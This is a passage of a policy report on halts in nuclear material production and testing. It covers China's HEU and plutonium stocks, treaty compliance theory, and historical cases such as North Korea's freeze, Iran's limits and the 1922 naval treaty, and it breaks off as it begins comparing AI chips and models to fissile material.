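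Some of this restraint may have been due to poverty. Tong Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, argues that China's leaders had no special insight into how few weapons were enough. Mao thought an arms race with the superpowers would be like "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Deng's government did not spend enough to ensure that its only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States, and in 1985 Deng told the armed forces to be patient. On this account, the low requirement hid the military's unmet demand. In the illustrative rule, the expense of more weapons (c) was high because the economy needed the money, while the gain from them (b) was not especially low. Such a halt would probably weaken as the country grew rich. However, Zhao's examples concern missiles and types of warhead, and do not show that the armed forces were asking for more plutonium or uranium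 when production stopped.

### The requirement rises

By Zhang's figures, China's arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in 2025. Kristensen and Korda estimate 620 in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that more warheads are in production for future missiles and other delivery systems. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030, although its latest report says that growth slowed in 2024, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

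To meet that projection, China would now have to add 76 warheads a year, going from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030. It added about 52 a year between 2019 and 2025, and about 20 during 2025. But it has built three fields with silos for up to 320 missiles and is adding silos for a larger type. Many of these missiles will be able to carry several warheads each. Korda considers the projection increasingly plausible.

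Zhao attributes the build-up to President Xi Jinping's belief that a stronger arsenal will improve China's position and steady its relations with the United States. Zhang suggests that Chinese leaders may want more confidence that they could retaliate after an attack. China says it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", as quoted in The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* (2026).

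Whatever the motive, a larger arsenal uses up the surplus even if the total stock stays the same. The table assumes a constant stock of 14 tonnes of HEU and 20 kg per warhead.

| Arsenal | HEU required | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 220 warheads (typical of the three decades after the halt) | 4.4 tonnes | 9.6 tonnes over |
| 620 warheads (January 2026) | 12.4 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes over |
| 1,000 warheads (Pentagon projection for 2030) | 20 tonnes | 6 tonnes short |
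| 1,000 warheads, with material for 3,000 more in reserve | 80 tonnes | 66 tonnes short |

On these figures China has not yet needed any new HEU, so the growth of its arsenal does not show that it has resumed production. But the margin is thin. At 25 kg per warhead, 620 warheads would take 15.5 tonnes, which is more than Zhang's central estimate of the stock but within his range of error. Because of that range, the shortage at 1,000 warheads with 20 kg each could be anywhere from 3 to 9 tonnes.

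The last row is Zhang's estimate of what a prudent government would want. He notes that the other nuclear powers hold enough material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals, and that China once had 3.5 to 4 times the plutonium its arsenal needed. But the American and Russian ratios are mostly left over from the Cold War, when both countries had far more warheads, and no planner chose them as a sensible reserve. China's ratio was high because its arsenal stayed small. The 6 tonnes follow from the Pentagon's projection, while the 66 tonnes depend on a guess about how much China wants to keep in store.

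### Zhang's sums on enrichment

China's enrichment capacity is expected to roughly double, from about 7.4 million units a year in 2020 to 15.4 million by the end of 2026. Zhang estimates that Lanzhou will have 5.8 million of that, Emeishan 5.4 million and Hanzhong 4.2 million. The total includes three plants, one at each site, that were complete but had not started when he described them in September.

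To find out whether power reactors need all this, Zhang added up supply and demand for 2010 to 2025.

| | Million separative work units |
|---|---|
| Produced in China | 92.4 |
| Imported as enriched uranium | +54 |
| Needed by power reactors | −88.8 |
| Exported | −17 |
| Left over | about 41 |

Zhang assumes that each gigawatt of reactor capacity needs 0.13 million units a year. At that rate, China's present 64 gigawatts need about 8.3 million units a year, and the surplus would supply them for about five years.

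Zhang then calculates that without Emeishan, Lanzhou, Hanzhong and imports would still have met civilian needs, with about 32 million units to spare. This second surplus seems too large. He also says that Emeishan could have made about 120 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by 2025, which is equivalent to about 25 million units of output at 210 units per kilogram. Subtracting that from the first surplus of 41 million leaves 16 million. The most likely explanation is that he did not subtract the 17 million units of exports from the second surplus. With exports subtracted, China could still have managed without Emeishan, but with less than two years of fuel in reserve, which is not obviously excessive for a country with 38 more reactors under construction.

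His forecast for 2035 also calls for caution. He expects Lanzhou, Hanzhong and imports to cover civilian demand until then and to build up another 41 million units. But by 2035 the reactors should need about 22 million units a year, and the two sites will have a capacity of 10 million at the end of 2026. Imports or further plants would have to supply most of the difference. A government that wanted to stop relying on foreign fuel would have good reason to use Emeishan for its power stations.

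### Has China started again?

China has the capacity to make more HEU. Producing the 6 tonnes it lacks for 1,000 warheads would take about 1.3 million separative work units, which the Emeishan enrichment plant could supply in less than three months at full capacity. Producing the 66 tonnes would take under three years. But any large plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has this potential, so capacity alone is weak evidence of what China is doing.

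Zhang infers that part of the expansion probably serves weapons. His best evidence is that China has offered Lanzhou and Hanzhong for international inspection and its civilian nuclear regulator covers both in its annual reports, but neither is true of Emeishan. The timing also looks suggestive. Work on a third large plant at Emeishan had stopped by mid-2020 and resumed late that year, as the arsenal was growing, according to Zhang (2026), in *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan*. National capacity was flat from 2019 to 2022 and then rose by nearly 40 percent in 2024. Still, a country that expanded its reactors and its arsenal in the same decade would show this pattern even if no uranium passed between them.

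Zhang calls the evidence circumstantial. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' June 2026 list of states still producing military material did not include China.

The civilian explanation accounts for most of the growth. China plans to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2030, which would need about 14.3 million units a year. Zhang's *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (2026) puts Chinese capacity at about 14.4 million units, enough for the 2030 target, before counting the newest plant at Emeishan. The United States is expanding too. It banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024, with waivers until January 2028, and has awarded $2.7 billion in contracts to expand domestic enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026).

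China could also fill the gap without using Emeishan's large new plants. It has two small enrichment plants, the old one at Heping and a pilot plant near Emeishan, which already serve military purposes other than weapons. In 2017 Zhang estimated that each could make more than a tonne of HEU a year. At that rate, the two could produce 6 tonnes in about three years. China therefore does not need the large plants to build 1,000 warheads, and their existence is not good evidence that it is making the uranium for that many. The large plants would matter much more if China wanted several thousand warheads.

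### Plutonium from power reactors

Experts disagree about whether China is short of plutonium. Zhang assumes 3.5 kg per warhead, so 1,000 warheads would need 0.6 tonnes more than he estimates China has. That gap is no larger than the margin of error in his estimate. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites another estimate that China already has enough for 860 to 1,300 weapons.

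New civilian plants could make up any shortfall. China has built a reprocessing plant at Jinta, in Gansu province, that can separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent power-reactor fuel. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, concluded from satellite images of steam and from other accounts that it was running by mid-2025, though China has not announced this. A second plant of the same size is complete and a third is under construction.

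Weapon designers can use such plutonium, but it contains more of the heavier isotopes they dislike. Breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, could provide better material. China has built two CFR-600 breeder reactors at Xiapu, in Fujian province. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026 (Zhang 2026, *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*). The Pentagon has said that the pair will restore China's ability to make weapon-grade plutonium.

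Robert Rust and a co-author argued on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, that the breeders are part of a civilian programme. China had planned such reactors since the 1960s and worked on them with Russia from 1992, long before it dug the new missile silos. Russia supplies the fuel on condition that China makes no military use of it or of the plutonium it yields, and there are more efficient ways to make plutonium for weapons. An industry source told Zhang that the second reactor also runs on Russian fuel, so the same condition should apply to it. China has finished two plants of its own that could supply later loads of fuel. Switching to that fuel might not end the condition, because it is tied to Russian technology as well as Russian fuel.

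If the second breeder ran on plutonium fuel, it would need about a tonne of plutonium a year, half of what the first Jinta plant can separate. Running it on Russian uranium solves one problem for the civilian explanation, but leaves China with little immediate use for the plutonium. Other states have also accumulated civilian plutonium they cannot use, however. Britain has about 117 tonnes, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, has about 44. China's decision to stop reporting its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2017 is more worrying than the quantity. Its last declaration was for 40.9 kg, and Zhang thinks an older pilot plant alone may have since raised the stockpile to 4 or 5 tonnes.

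### The states that never stopped

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not declared moratoria. The estimates below come from Kristensen and Korda, including their appendix. The warhead figures are for January 2026, and the stock figures are for the start of 2025.

| | Warheads | Plutonium for weapons | HEU | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 190 | 0.73 tonnes, ±0.17 | About 6 tonnes, for naval fuel | Plutonium for weapons, HEU for submarines |
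| Pakistan | About 170 | 0.62 tonnes, ±0.21 | 5.5 tonnes, ±1.6 | Both for weapons |
| Israel | About 90 | 0.87 tonnes, ±0.1 | Perhaps 0.3 tonnes | Plutonium |
| North Korea | About 60 | 0.04 tonnes | 0.3 to 1.9 tonnes | Plutonium, and probably HEU |

India and Pakistan have little reason to think they have enough weapon material. India's weapon plutonium is enough for about 180 warheads at 4 kg each, slightly fewer than it already has, and its arsenal is growing. Pakistan runs four plutonium production reactors. In May 2025 the two countries fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles.

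North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the United States but is now expanding fastest for its size. It doubled its capacity to make weapon-grade material between 2021 and 2025, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) reported that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited another enrichment plant in June 2026 and said that capacity must keep growing. With this plant, the country could make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to an estimate in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is enough for 15 warheads a year at 25 kg each.

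Israel is an exception. It has enough plutonium for more than 200 warheads at 4 kg each, over twice its estimated arsenal, which has not been growing. Yet analysts believe it still runs its early-1960s reactor at Dimona, and in 2025 it stepped up work nearby on what may be a replacement. Israel may need the reactor to make tritium, which decays and has to be replaced. The estimate of its plutonium assumes that the reactor has spent part of its time making tritium since 1997.

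### Do the four moratoria still hold?

None of the four states that declared moratoria appears to have resumed production for weapons. Russia still makes HEU for reactors, which its moratorium allows. This evidence about how the plants are used cannot show how firmly each government would keep its promise if it ran short of material.

So far none of Britain, France, Russia and the United States is close to running short of material, and all four can enlarge their arsenals a good deal without restarting a reactor. Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, and it no longer publishes how many it has. France is adding two squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, and Kristensen and Korda expect its stockpile to grow. The treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

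| | Warheads | Plutonium in or available for weapons | Warheads it would fill at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 | 38.4 tonnes | 9,600 |
| Russia | About 4,400 | 88 tonnes | 22,000 |
| Britain | Limit of 260 | 3.2 tonnes | 800 |
| France | About 290 | 6 tonnes | 1,500 |
| China, for comparison | About 620 | 2.9 tonnes | 725 |

These governments are responding to a more dangerous world by holding on to old material. France, for example, plans to build new warheads from recovered material. By leaving its plutonium disposal agreement, Russia may have ended its pledge under that agreement to keep 25 tonnes of former weapon plutonium, enough for over 6,000 warheads, out of military use. In May 2025 the United States stopped diluting its surplus plutonium for disposal and offered it to industry instead.

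The United States is also regaining the ability to make HEU. In September 2025 it ordered a pilot enrichment plant to produce HEU for naval reactors and low-enriched uranium for making tritium. Neither use would break the 1992 pledge, which covers only material for nuclear explosives. But a working plant would make it easier for a future government to resume production for weapons.

The four moratoria have therefore lasted through worsening relations, but they have never required a government to go without material it wanted. China is the only one of the five oldest nuclear powers that may soon need more material than its old stock holds, and the only one that outside analysts suspect of preparing to resume production.

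## Has any state stopped something it still wanted?

The five oldest nuclear powers probably all had enough material when they stopped producing it or soon afterwards, so their halts cannot show whether a state will give up material it still wants. Other halts might show this. Political scientists have also argued for decades about the broader question of whether treaties make governments do anything they would not have done anyway.

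### Why kept treaties may prove little

By the early 1990s several scholars of international law had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, although other states rarely punish those that don't. They concluded that punishment mattered little and that most breaches came from vague wording, a lack of means or events outside a government's control. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance was common and punishment rare, but disputed the conclusions these scholars had drawn.

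Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. Most existing treaties are therefore easy for members to keep, and a good record of compliance with them does not show how states would behave under a harder treaty. Downs and his co-authors imagine a school board member who goes to concerts and counts mistakes. Orchestras that have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, although those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

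A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A ban on production has almost no depth for a state with a large surplus. Many Cold War agreements were shallow too. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two superpowers already had or were building. The second, in 1979, allowed them to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent.

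Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because cheating becomes more tempting. In a worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country expects cheating to bring two rounds of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If this argument is right, states may give up things they want, but only under a credible threat of punishment. Downs and his co-authors found this pattern in trade, where stricter rules came with easier retaliation.

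The weak point in measuring a treaty's depth is the estimate of what states would have done without it. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range warheads by 40 percent look deep, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them because the political system whose behaviour they would use as the baseline no longer existed. This is reasonable for the 1991 treaty, signed as the Soviet Union was falling apart, but less so for the 1987 treaty. If a government's change of mind always counts as something it would have done anyway, no treaty can be deep.

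Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the American government, drew a bleaker conclusion from the history of arms talks since the 1920s. In *House of Cards*, he described an "Arms Control Paradox" in which the states with most reason to limit their weapons are the least willing to do so, because the hostility that makes an agreement necessary also prevents it. Payne's tribute to Gray, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), quotes his verdict that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, credits him with saying that it works best when it is needed least, and adds that the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain or France.

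The four declared moratoria fit Gray's view, since Gorbachev declared his as the Cold War was ending and the others followed once it was over. But the claim is hard to test, because a defender can say that any agreement between enemies failed in the end, and that the parties to any lasting agreement were no longer really enemies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that applies Gray's argument to authoritarian opponents, adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. That may be so, but an agreement that one side breaks may still have held for years, and those years matter for a halt in production.

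Other researchers think hostile states can still reach agreements. According to War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. The political scientist Jane Vaynman thinks uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make a deal between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Inspection as the obstacle

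Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why they seldom do. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation, by letting inspectors in, but inspectors also see other things, and what they learn may help the rival in a war.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches it. With simpler letters, and leaving out the discount for gains that come later, a deal holds if

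S × [p + (1 − p) × d] ≥ p × G − k

Here S is what the two sides together save by not arming or fighting, which they can use to reward restraint. p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, and k is the expense of trying. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

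Suppose S is 10, p is 0.1 and k is 1. If G is 50, the temptation is 4, and the rival needs to catch at least one attempt in three. If G is 80, the temptation is 7, and the rival needs to catch two in three. When intelligence agencies can catch that many from outside, as with battleships, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise, it depends on whether the necessary inspections would reveal too much.

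A surplus makes G small. If G is 5, the expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the expense of 1, so the state will not produce even without a deal. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting, because nobody needs an agreement to stop a state from doing what it doesn't want to do. The nuclear powers were roughly in this position in the 1990s.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however badly the state wanted the weapon. Under the illustrative rule in this report's first section, by contrast, a state well short of its requirement keeps producing even during a verified joint halt. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman allow one side to compensate the other. A state that gives up a weapon gets concessions in return, and both sides save the money they would have spent on arming.

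Their historical evidence on inspection is good. Iraq had abandoned its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to keep inspectors out even when he had nothing to hide.

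A comparison from the Cold War is less convincing. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which made missile silos easy to count. But the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles in 1964 and had more land-based ones than the United States by 1972, which may explain its agreement just as well. Inspectors would have had fairly few large plants to watch under a production cutoff, which makes it more likely that Moscow's smaller stockpile, rather than verification, was the main obstacle in the 1960s.

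### Can a treaty hold back a willing signatory?

Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether the commitment caused this or whether the countries that signed would have avoided restrictions anyway. After correcting for that possibility, she estimated the difference at 13 points.

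In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argued that a treaty can both attract governments that intend to comply and constrain them later, when they face temptations they didn't foresee but breaking their word would damage their reputation. When they reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection, the correction reduced the estimated effect by only about a quarter. Other statistical choices accounted for most of the gap between the two studies. However, both studies examined a rule about currency payments, which is very different from a rule about weapons.

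The closest equivalent for nuclear weapons is a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how they compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. In a given year, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with about a tenth of the members.

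This would be a large effect if the treaty caused it. But governments can want a bomb secretly, so statistical matching can't fully account for what they want. Of 13 studies, six found that members were less likely to seek weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. CSIS suggests that statistics may not be able to answer the question. Individual cases are few, but they sometimes leave evidence of what a government wanted.

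### North Korea's plutonium freeze, 1994 to 2002

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its only plutonium production reactor, at Yongbyon. The fuel contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for six or seven warheads at 4 kg each. Two much larger reactors were under construction, and American officials thought the two could produce enough plutonium for about 30 weapons a year. American intelligence estimated that the country had enough plutonium from earlier years for at most one or two bombs, so it had no surplus.

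The United States sought UN sanctions, and the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to a freeze. Kim died three weeks later, and his son's government signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October. North Korea would shut the reactor, leave the spent fuel untouched and stop building the larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors less suited to making weapon plutonium and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

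The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years under continuous inspection. In the late 1990s, however, North Korea acquired centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which offered a second route to a bomb. After American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, the consortium stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted the reactor early in 2003 and then separated the plutonium in the stored fuel. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

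North Korea is about as clear a case as one could expect of a state that stopped producing material while it still wanted more. It searched for centrifuges during the freeze and quickly turned the stored fuel into weapon material afterwards, which suggests that it wanted bombs as well as the oil, the reactors and better relations with Washington that its leaders clearly valued. This evidence counts against the argument that it had never much wanted the plutonium and built the plants as something to sell.

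The case also fits Coe and Vaynman's account of inspection. Yongbyon was a known site, and inspectors could see whether its reactor was running. When they asked in 1993 to visit two places nearby where they suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste, the government refused, saying they were military sites. The Agreed Framework postponed that dispute for years. The agreement covered what outsiders could check at acceptable risk to North Korea, and the enrichment programme grew elsewhere.

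The two larger reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them, even after the collapse. It is now expanding production again, but more than three decades after the agreement its arsenal is still only about twice what those reactors might have supplied in a single year.

### Iran's enrichment limits

Iran said that its enrichment was for power stations, but whatever the purpose, it accepted far less capacity than it had said it would need. In July 2014 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the country would need 190,000 separative work units a year. A year later Iran agreed to run 5,060 old centrifuges, which could do roughly 5,000 units. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 210 units, so those centrifuges could make about 24 kg a year, enough for one average warhead. The capacity that Khamenei wanted could have made enough for 36.

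Khamenei conceded that the country did not need all this at once, and the limit on centrifuges was to last only ten years, so Iran was partly agreeing to wait. It still gave up working equipment. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, which took effect the following January, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and disposed of what it had already enriched to nearly 20 percent. Under the full agreement of July 2015, it removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

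Iran agreed to a deal mainly because of sanctions, which had cut its oil exports by more than half since 2011. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get them lifted. His election fits Vaynman's idea that a change of leader can make a deal possible, although Khamenei kept the final say. The interim agreement gave Iran about $7 billion in sanctions relief, and the full agreement lifted most of the international sanctions on its oil and banks.

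Inspectors could visit the reactors and centrifuge plants often, but they had no easy access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this limit made the deal possible, because inspectors at a base might have collected targets for a later attack. Critics thought the limit left a serious gap.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019, five and a half years after the interim deal took effect. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a higher level than it had reached before the agreement. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025.

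A second, much shorter bargain began in June 2026, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum after another war. According to American officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without permanently ending them. In July, according to Xinhua's *Iran ceases fulfilling obligations under MoU as U.S. violated commitments* (2026), Iran said it had stopped carrying out its obligations because the United States had broken its own. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iranian officials have also refused to send enriched uranium abroad under any deal, although they agreed to do so in 2015. After what has happened since then, they have little reason to give up uranium they can't quickly replace in return for sanctions relief that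 the next US president can cancel.

### The battleship holiday of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large classes of battleships and battlecruisers, together known as capital ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped these programmes. The three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan 315,000. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936.

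The admirals still wanted the ships. The Japanese navy asked for tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's, but had to accept 60 percent after American codebreakers learned that Tokyo would settle for it. The United States stopped work on 13 capital ships and turned two of them into aircraft carriers. The US Navy sank another, the *Washington*, in weapons tests when it was about three-quarters complete.

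The people who paid for the ships were less keen. The navy was taking nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget, and many members of Congress doubted that the American programme was worth finishing. All three governments might have built fewer ships even without a treaty, so the agreement probably changed their plans less than the scrapped ships suggest. But none of them wanted to stop alone. Battleships were useful mainly against other battleships, so a country had much less reason to build them once its rivals stopped.

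The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which were much harder to distinguish from civilian industry and civilians. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast as evidence for their theory, and it is some of their best because the countries and the period are the same.

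Smaller violations were common. Japan built cruisers well over the permitted weight, and two American carriers exceeded the standard limit by about 3,000 tons each, which the US government defended as an allowance for extra protection. Downs and colleagues count such breaches as evidence that ambitious treaties need enforcement. They also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but Japan laid it down in 1937, after the treaty had expired. States largely complied with the ban on new battleships.

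Competition moved to heavy cruisers, which the 1922 treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. By then the army and navy had gained much more power in Tokyo, and saving money no longer outweighed their wish for a larger fleet.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

Nuclear tests produce knowledge, and a state can have all it needs for a while. In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. Eisenhower offered to stop at the end of October, and the United States set off 37 devices in the seven weeks before that deadline. The Soviet Union held its last two tests before the pause in early November. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then did not test for almost three years.

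Both superpowers expected to want more tests. American weapon laboratories had new warheads to develop for missiles and missile defence, and the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs argued against a long pause. Public fear of radioactive fallout did much to overcome their opposition. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. By early 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition to end testing. Eisenhower also hoped the pause would help talks on a permanent ban.

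No treaty bound either side. The pause survived the collapse of the Paris summit and France's first test in 1960, but not the Berlin crisis of the following summer. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, evidently after preparing for some time, and set off more than 50 devices in little over two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

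Public fear only partly restrained testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where little fallout escapes. This ended the tests that frightened people but let the governments continue the ones they needed for new weapons. Well over half of all American tests came after the treaty.

The later pause has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France suspended its tests in 1992 but resumed in 1995, when Chirac announced a final series of up to eight, partly to gather data for computer simulations. He ended the series in January 1996, after six tests and worldwide protests. China kept testing until 29 July 1996. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban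 Treaty that September.

France and China finished the tests they had planned before stopping, so their halts are closer to the surplus cases than to the others in this section. The American halt is less clear. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, but its laboratories wanted more tests to check that old warheads were safe and reliable. In 1992, against the wishes of President Bush, Congress imposed a nine-month pause and allowed up to 15 further tests before a final stop in 1996. President Bill Clinton decided not to hold any of them. His government instead gave the laboratories billions of dollars a year for supercomputers, lasers and other ways of studying warheads without exploding them.

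The halt in testing also protects the American lead. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey 2025), specialists warn that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up on knowledge it already has. In 1960, Herter made the same kind of argument for a production cutoff. Protecting the American lead does not explain why China, with only about 45 tests, has accepted the halt for so long.

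The pause has lasted through Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998, the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 and six North Korean tests. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it remained unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The treaty has still not entered into force, although a 179th country has ratified it. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the voluntary moratorium as now in question.

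A state can make a small nuclear test harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and American officials suspect China of doing so. In September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) links the experiment to the allegations against China. If the allegations are true, the halt in testing has held for large explosions but not for all small ones.

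### What took the place of surplus

North Korea and Iran are counterexamples to the strict version of the surplus argument, that no state stops making something it still wants. The battleship treaty and the first test pause are less clear counterexamples, because the navies wanted more battleships and the laboratories wanted more tests than some of their political leaders did.

| Halt | Was more still wanted? | What took the place of surplus | How long it lasted |
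|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean plutonium | Yes | Payment in oil and reactors, after threats of sanctions and force | 8 years |
| Iranian enrichment | Yes, by Khamenei's stated requirement | Pressure from sanctions, and relief from them | 5½ years |
| Battleships | Yes by the navies, less so by those who paid | A mutual limit that saved money | Almost 15 years |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes, after a rush to finish current series | Public fear of fallout | Almost 3 years |
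| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Little in France and China, more in the United States | Mostly enough test data; in the United States also a vote in Congress and money for the laboratories | 30 years so far |

In the illustrative rule, surplus lowers b, the state's own gain from having more. The substitutes for surplus mostly leave b unchanged and affect other terms. Sanctions raise c, the expense of continuing, and so does an offer of payment, because a state that continues gives up the money. Public fear raises r, the harm that production does at home. A mutual limit removes a, the loss from stopping while a rival continues.

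This may explain why the substitutes did not last. As long as b stays high, a state has a reason to resume once the compensation stops or the public worries about something else. North Korea restarted its reactor within months of losing its oil, and Iran passed its limits about a year after American sanctions returned. Each halt depended on another government continuing to provide something in return. Britain's 1958 offer to stop production if Washington supplied the material it still needed was sounder in this respect, because Britain would have kept the material even if relations had worsened.

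Among the four older halts, the battleship treaty withstood the most. It lasted through several changes of government in every capital and a worldwide depression, though the depression made saving money more attractive. Each party could see that the others were complying, and each saved money every year the treaty lasted. The American and Soviet production cuts of 1964 had some of the same appeal but required much less. The test halt that began in the 1990s has lasted longest, but it is also the one in which the states had the least left to gain when they stopped.

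These five cases can't be used to estimate the odds of a halt, because they were chosen from halts that took place and became well known. Nobody has a complete list of the occasions when a state wanted more of a weapon and others tried to stop it. Five successes would be a respectable record out of ten such occasions, but rare exceptions out of 200. A complete list would include the failed cutoff proposals of the 1950s and 1960s and the decades of unsuccessful efforts to persuade India and Pakistan to stop producing.

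## Does anything in AI correspond to a surplus?

Most of the substitutes for surplus in the earlier halts, such as payment and public fear, wore off within a few years. A frontier halt would be more likely to last if governments came to hold more AI than they needed, as the nuclear powers did with plutonium. Whether that can happen depends on what in AI corresponds to the stockpile, and on whether a government can say how much AI is enough.

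### Chips, models or capability

Proposals for controlling AI usually treat computer chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, because compute largely determines what an AI system can do and chips are physical objects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips to uranium and model training to enrichment, so the trained model would correspond to highly enriched uranium (HEU).

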